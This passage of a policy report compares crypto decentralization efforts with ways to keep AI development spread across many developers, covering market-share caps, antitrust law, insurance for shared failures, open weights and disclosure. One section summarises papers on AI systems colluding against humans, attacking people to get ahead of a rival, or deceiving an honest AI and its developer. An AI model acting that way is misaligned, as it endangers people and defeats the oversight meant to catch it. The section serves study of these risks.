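Konwinski wants a research commons, funded publicly and privately, where scientists can work on leading models without joining a private laboratory. The commons would let more people find mistakes without necessarily adding another competitor to the race, although Konwinski admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

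Companies could also cooperate while remaining separate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

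Support may not be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-seeking companies whose AI can get ahead of what safety research can handle. In one version, the danger grows in proportion to that gap, and companies can remain stuck in a race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can. They would then give up very little progress by slowing down, but each might still race because it expected the others to.

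Another option is to help the most careful developer win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer who is much more careful than the rest often improves safety, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more careful can make things worse. A government would therefore need to judge how careful each company is, which is difficult when all of them advertise their commitment to safety.

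### AI systems that take each other's side

Having many developers could protect people even if every AI had the wrong goals, provided the AIs held one another back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that they would collude against humans instead. It also describes how rivalry could lead one AI to attack people early to get ahead of another. The paper calls a strategy of playing AIs against each other hard to formalize, and treats making each one safe as an absolute prerequisite.

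Collusion is a smaller problem if at least one capable AI is truly on people's side, since it would have no reason to join. But the others might deceive it, or persuade its developer that nothing was wrong. People could try to break up collusion by rewarding any AI that exposed it, much as competition authorities reward the first company to confess to a cartel. Whether that would work depends on whether people could offer an AI more than it would gain by colluding.

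The number of AI companies may not determine how many AIs could collude. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI could emerge from an economy of many specialised AI agents that trade and cooperate, because using one giant model for every task would cost too much. One company could supply thousands of those agents, and agents from rival companies would have ordinary business reasons to communicate. People would want the agents to cooperate on most tasks, so it could be hard to notice when they began to collude.

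## Which of these mechanisms could work among AI developers

People who want to keep several AI developers competitive could borrow most of the methods that crypto's campaigners tried. Hardly anyone has tested these methods on AI developers, so nearly all judgements about what would work are inferences. Competition law is the main exception, because lawyers have studied how it applies to agreements between AI companies.

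### Promised ceilings

A developer could promise to limit its share of sales, its share of the world's AI computing power, or its technical lead. A limit on sales would most resemble the 22% pledges of Ethereum's staking services, but a developer could obey it and still keep its best model for its own use. A limit on computing power would restrain private use as well. A limit on the lead would address the danger most directly, but outsiders would struggle to check it because developers keep much of the evidence private.

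Even an honest developer might not know when it had reached a ceiling on sales. Anyone can look up Ethereum's total stake, but one investor estimated OpenAI's share of business spending in 2025 at 27% and another at 56%.

The leader would also have strong reasons to refuse a cap. Suppose developers had adopted a 25% ceiling at the end of 2025, when Menlo Ventures put Anthropic at 40% of business spending and OpenAI at 27%. Anthropic would have had to turn away more than a third of its business. OpenAI was over the limit too, so the remaining suppliers would have had to grow from 33% of the market to 50%. Rocket Pool lacked the capacity to take the customers a cap on Lido would have turned away, and smaller AI developers might lack the chips to serve the extra demand.

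Lido's owners rejected a cap that would mainly have limited their future growth. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, which it can afford only if its sales keep growing fast. These cases suggest that a leading developer would accept a low cap only if a government imposed it or its competitors accepted one too.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine two other proposed promises that a leader might find easier to make. Under the Windfall Clause, a developer would agree in advance to give away profits above some threshold, which would make winning less lucrative but leave the winner just as powerful. The Assist Clause comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and start helping it. Keeping that promise might reduce racing, but it would also leave one fewer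 developer.

### When rivals agree on a limit

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to accept a ceiling together. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans independent companies from making agreements that restrict competition, so a promise that one developer makes entirely on its own should fall outside it. But Hua and Belfield explain that an agreement between competitors to limit output or sales is normally illegal "by object", meaning the authorities need not show that it did any harm. In the United States, courts applying section 1 of the Sherman Act similarly treat agreements between competitors to restrict output or divide up customers as illegal in themselves.

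The EU rule covers informal agreements, even ones nobody carries out, and it applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be $6.8 billion.

After the London meeting of mining pools in 2014, GHash and Peernova both announced caps of about 40%. If two leading AI companies did the same after a meeting, a court might well infer that they had an agreement.

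The EU allows some restrictive agreements under Article 101(3), but the companies must prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- Substantial competition remains.

An agreed ceiling would probably fail the third condition, because governments could protect competition in less restrictive ways, such as making it easier to switch suppliers. Hua and Belfield note that companies rarely have a good case for exempting an agreement that is illegal by object.

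American courts judge less blatant restrictions by the "rule of reason", which weighs a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering. A ceiling meant to keep rivals in business would be slightly easier to defend, because its purpose is to preserve competition. But judges would have good reason to distrust rivals who decided among themselves how much competition there should be.

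A current lawsuit shows how little evidence plaintiffs need to file a suit, though it concerns the pace of development rather than market shares. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Scripps News reported that the alleged victims are paying subscribers, who may have received worse products as a result (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

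The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, and have no leaked emails. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief acknowledged that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. In the plaintiffs' view, this sequence shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Crypto's campaigners wanted pools and staking services to make their promises as publicly as possible, but lawyers may now advise AI companies against making such promises in public.

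AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The idea has some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

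Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Two suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan.

Companies currently have little general guidance on cooperating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked for ideas for new ones in February 2026, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC asked, among other things, whether companies needed more advice on sharing information and data. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine whether and how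 developers can work together on safety standards.

The old guidelines generally left collaborations alone if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants to restore that limit and set a 25% limit for joint research. Neither limit would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which together had 67% of business spending by Menlo's figures. But several smaller developers could fit under 25% and share research costs, which might help them keep up with the leaders. This suggests that letting smaller developers collaborate would do more for pluralism than letting the leaders coordinate.

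A law that capped every developer's market share would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not be agreeing with each other to limit themselves. Regulators would still have to decide which market to measure and what to do when a developer has more customers than the cap allows.

### Asking large customers to spread their business

The campaigns against Prysm and Geth worked largely because a few companies ran large numbers of validators. The AI counterpart would be to persuade governments, cloud companies and other big customers to buy from several developers.

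Many large organizations already use models from more than one AI developer. In a survey of 100 large companies reported by EMARKETER, the share using or testing at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in a year. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, added Anthropic's models to its Copilot assistant for businesses in 2025. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

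Buying from several developers does not necessarily keep them in balance. OpenAI still received more than half of spending in the EMARKETER survey, and companies tended to use different developers' models for different work. A company that has never tried its second supplier's model on its most important task may not be able to switch quickly when its first supplier's model fails.

The survey did not measure the cost of switching, but it seems to matter. Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed suppliers in a year, though many of the others may have been satisfied. EMARKETER advises companies to limit changes of provider to keep costs down. A business that switches may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and get new security approvals. Validators can switch more easily because another client does the same job by the same rules.

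A layer of software between customers and models could reduce these costs. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "judges" that score models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and "routers" that use those scores and the customer's preferences to choose a model for each question. The paper argues that this would help small developers with excellent specialised models, who now struggle because most people use one chatbot for everything. Several of its authors work at Martian, which sells routing software.

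Routers could make it very easy to move business between developers. But if most routers relied on similar judges, they might all send most questions to the same model. A dominant router company would also have a lot of power over developers, much as Ethereum's leading builders have over what goes into blocks. And a router that picks one model per question spreads spending but doesn't catch mistakes. By contrast, Vouch, a program some validators use to run several clients, votes only when enough of the clients agree.

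Any single customer may also have less influence than Coinbase did. By moving half its validators, Coinbase cut Geth's share by 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points. If the Pentagon had spent a full $200 million with Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, that would have been about 1.2% of the company's revenue. Cloud companies have far more influence because they resell models to thousands of customers, but the biggest ones also invest in the developers or compete with them.

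Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to punish one. The Pentagon was able to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because it had other developers to turn to. So buying from many developers may do more to protect governments than to protect pluralism.

### Charging for shared failures

Ethereum's penalties grow when many validators fail together. An AI counterpart would make customers or developers pay more when many others rely on the same model.

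Insurers have a reason to charge this way without any new rule. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. On average it pays out $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer. It also needs reserves for bad years. The table is based on the assumptions that these reserves cost the insurer 5% a year and must be large enough for 999 years out of 1,000.

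| Hypothetical pattern of failures | Reserves beyond average losses | Annual cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer's failures are independent | about $30 million | $10,150 |
| Customers divide equally among five models that fail independently | $1.9 billion | $19,500 |
| All customers use one model and fail together | $9.9 billion | $59,500 |

In this example, customers of a single dominant model would pay about three times as much as customers spread across five independent ones. Real models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the saving would be smaller.

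Insurers can charge these prices only if they know which model each customer's product runs on, and many customers may not know this either. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI failures. Then nobody would pay for the shared risk until the failure happened, and the injured customers would have to sue.

Liability for a disaster would probably be easy to ignore beforehand, like Ethereum's harshest penalty, which most Geth users ignored until campaigners publicised it. Ethereum can take the penalty directly from a validator's deposit, and it slashes only for offences that software can prove, whereas courts could spend years deciding whether a model caused a loss.

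Regulators could instead impose small, frequent penalties, as Buterin proposed for missed votes. Service outages would be a good place to start because they are easy to verify. For example, a developer could owe each customer a larger refund when an outage affected many customers. That would give a popular developer a stronger reason to prevent outages, and a developer with fewer customers would spend slightly less to serve each one.

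The international Basel rules require banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The amount depends partly on how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. Regulators could set a similar surcharge for AI models, but they would first need to know who relies on each model.

### Moving decisions away from the leader

Under Stratum V2 and DATUM, miners can write their own block templates and still share rewards through a pool. A company that downloads an open-weight model can similarly decide how to adapt it and when to update it, and the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copy.

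Buterin wants governments to go further and "mandate more diffusion" (quoted by MEXC). His reasoning in *Decentralization does not lose commerciality* (2026), a translation of his essay *Balance of Power*, is that large organisations have always had advantages of scale, but ideas and skilled people leaked out to smaller ones. Now customers can use proprietary software without being able to inspect or change it, so control does not spread along with the ideas.

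Several of Buterin's suggestions have clear AI counterparts:

- **Common standards**, such as the EU's requirement that devices use USB-C sockets. AI already has a voluntary example in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A company that has connected its databases this way can keep the connections when it changes models.
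- **Freedom for employees to join competitors.** Buterin supports a ban on non-compete agreements, so that know-how moves with people. A court blocked a nationwide American ban in 2024, but California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, has long refused to enforce most such agreements.
- **A tax on closed products**, which would fall to zero if a company shared its technology. For a leading AI developer, secrecy may be worth more than any tax a government would dare to charge, so many might simply pay.
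- **Compatible products made without permission**, such as ink for another company's printers. An AI version might be a program that copies a customer's chat history and settings to a competing service.

Portability rules could support the last of these. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and starting in January 2027 it bans them from charging for the move. A rule for AI could cover the customer's conversations, instructions and training examples.

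A government could also make developers release the weights of older models. By Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison, the best open-weight model is only six or seven months behind the leaders, so requiring release a year after each model's launch would give people little that they couldn't already get elsewhere. A much shorter delay would spread more power, but it would weaken the incentive to invest and put dangerous abilities in more hands.

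Bitcoin's experience suggests that few companies will run their own AI models just because they can. Miners in shared pools write their own block templates for no more than about 5% of blocks, since doing so takes work and earns them almost nothing. Running a leading open-weight model takes far more hardware than running a Bitcoin node, and most companies would have to rent it from the same few cloud providers. To encourage miners to write their own templates, the mining pool OCEAN halved its fee for those who did. Governments might similarly offer tax credits or contracts to companies that run their own models.

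Diffusion can also reduce variety, since developers who train their models on a competitor's answers may copy its mistakes.

A leader could also give up some control without getting smaller. MEXC reports that Buterin thinks Lido's structure makes people fear it less than they would fear a single company with the same share of stake, which was then about 24%. Stakers can now delay or veto decisions by LDO holders. A leading AI developer could let elected customers or independent trustees delay certain decisions, such as cutting off an entire country. This might reduce the harm a dominant developer could do, but people outside the group with the veto would still depend on its goodwill.

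### Helping smaller developers

Donations keep Ethereum's smaller client teams going. In AI, governments can offer computing power and grants. In 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed to it, so it helps people outside the big companies but doesn't make them independent of those companies.

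Public money is unlikely to put a new company in the lead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, so a grant of $1 billion a year would cover only about 2.5% of a year's spending at that rate. It would cover a much larger share of the cost of keeping a developer within six months or a year of the leaders. That may be enough to give customers an alternative, provided the gap doesn't widen.

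Like the makers of the Ethereum client ethrex, a new AI developer may need a track record that it can't get without customers, even if it has enough money. Governments could help by becoming early customers for work where mistakes wouldn't do too much harm.

Another developer also adds less to pluralism if its models resemble everyone else's. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 Americans to choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity in ten situations. In one, someone with little savings wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day. An AI that puts autonomy first writes the letter, while one that puts helpfulness first goes through the person's finances before writing anything.

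Mitic and colleagues gave the same choices to leading models. Of the 23 that answered consistently enough to include, none put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the people did. The models covered about 39% of the range of human preferences in any one direction and about 2% across all four dimensions combined, so the 2% figure alone overstates the gap. The trend is more worrying for pluralism. Newer versions gave less weight to autonomy in five of the six model families, so competition had not made the companies' values more varied.

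Mitic and colleagues also calculated how far the best available model falls short of each person's ideal. With two imaginary models, one designed around honesty alone and the other around autonomy alone, the average shortfall would be 47% smaller than with all 23 real ones. The calculation unrealistically assumes that somebody who cares slightly more about autonomy than anything else would be happiest with a model designed around autonomy alone. The study also tested default behaviour, which users can partly change with instructions. Still, it suggests that grants would do more good if they favoured developers with unusual aims or independently collected data.

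### Finding out which model a product runs on

Trackers of Bitcoin mining underestimated its concentration until b10c compared the jobs that pools sent to miners. AI products can hide concentration too. If five assistants each have 20% of users, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000. But if three of them run on the same developer's model, the developers' shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the index is 4,400.

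A simple remedy is to require companies to disclose the base model behind each product and roughly how many people use the product. The EU's AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build on those models, but those companies don't have to make all of it public. Insurers and large customers would benefit from public disclosure as much as regulators would.

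Disclosure is much less burdensome than the other methods, and most of them depend on it. Companies might object that their choice of supplier is a trade secret. A product that uses a router might switch models from one question to the next, so the company would have to report averages. Auditors could check for false reports by comparing answers, since a near-perfect match on wrong answers would be suspicious.

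Measuring concentration doesn't reduce it by itself, but it gives campaigners and regulators evidence to act on. Anyone can see that two pools find nearly half of Bitcoin's blocks, and few miners have left them for that reason.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences between blockchains and AI affect all of these methods, and most of them make pluralism harder to preserve.

**Ethereum clients follow one specification, but AI models have no common one.** If two clients disagree about a block, at least one of them has a bug or the specification is unclear. Two good AI answers to the same question may look nothing alike. This makes pluralism harder, because customers can't swap models without testing them and can't always tell from a disagreement that something is wrong. The advantage is that no single faulty document can cause errors in every model, the way the Pectra specification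 did in three clients, although shared training data may still do so.

**Blockchains have known danger thresholds, but AI doesn't.** Ethereum's campaigners could point to one-third and two-thirds of stake, and Superphiz derived the 22% pledge from those numbers. An AI developer with 30% of sales might be dangerous if its best model were far ahead, while one with 60% might not be if customers had equally good alternatives. Campaigning is harder without a threshold because nobody knows when to warn people, but partial progress is more worthwhile. Cutting a client from 84% of validators to 70%, still above two-thirds, would barely have reduced the danger of a false chain. AI has no known threshold that a developer must fall below before a smaller share helps.

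**Miners can leave a pool within minutes.** GHash fell from about half of Bitcoin's hashrate to about a third within days. People can cancel a chatbot subscription almost as fast, but a large company may need months to replace a model used throughout its software. Slow switching makes it harder to punish a leader that misbehaves, but it also offers some protection against a sudden takeover. Qubic quickly gained nearly a quarter of Monero's mining power by paying miners to switch, and an AI company could not win over business customers as fast. On balance, slow switching probably makes pluralism harder, because the leaders already have the customers.

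**Users can fork a blockchain.** If large stakers on Ethereum form a cartel, users can switch to a new version that destroys the cartel's stake, and this threat gives large stakers a reason to behave. AI users can copy open weights, which keeps an old model available, but they can't copy the data centres that train the next one. Only governments have a comparable power over a developer, and using it would concentrate power in government instead, so pluralism is much harder to maintain among AI developers than on a blockchain.

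**A lead in AI may compound.** If a developer's best model helps it build a better one, slow remedies could come too late. Lido took more than two years to fall from about 32% of stake to under 21%, whereas a developer that works twice as fast as its rival could triple a six-month lead in one year. Governments would therefore have to set up disclosure, portability and insurance rules before any developer was clearly dominant. This may be the most serious difference between crypto and AI, but its size depends on whether rivals speed up too.

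**AI developers have names and addresses, which makes pluralism easier.** Cardano could not stop large operators from opening more pools because it had no way to tell who owned each pool. Regulators can demand a company's ownership records and count all its subsidiaries together, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A cap or surcharge that fails on a blockchain could therefore work on AI companies, at least within one country. Applying the same rule to American and Chinese developers would take an international agreement.

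The last two columns of the table are inferences, except that Hua and Belfield describe the legal obstacle to agreed ceilings.

| Mechanism | Result in crypto | AI counterpart | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised ceilings | Lido refused, and the services that promised never grew large enough to test it | Limits on a developer's sales, computing power or lead | Leaders depend on growth, and competition law bans most agreed limits |
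| Pressure on large customers | Helped end the dominance of Prysm and Geth | Governments, cloud companies and big firms buy from several developers | Switching takes work, and different models share many errors |
| Charges for shared failures | Did little until campaigners publicised the danger | Insurance, refunds or capital rules that depend on how many people rely on a model | Insurers often can't tell which model a product uses, and nobody could pay for the worst disasters |
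| Moving decisions away from the leader | Few miners write their own templates | Open weights, common standards and portability | Running a model takes expensive hardware, and few customers gain much from it |
| Support for smaller teams | Keeps minority clients going, with no measured effect on shares | Public computing power, grants and early contracts | Leading models cost tens of billions of dollars a year to develop and run |
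| Measurement | Exposed dominant clients and likely proxy pools | Public disclosure of base models | Companies guard their choice of supplier and can change it often |
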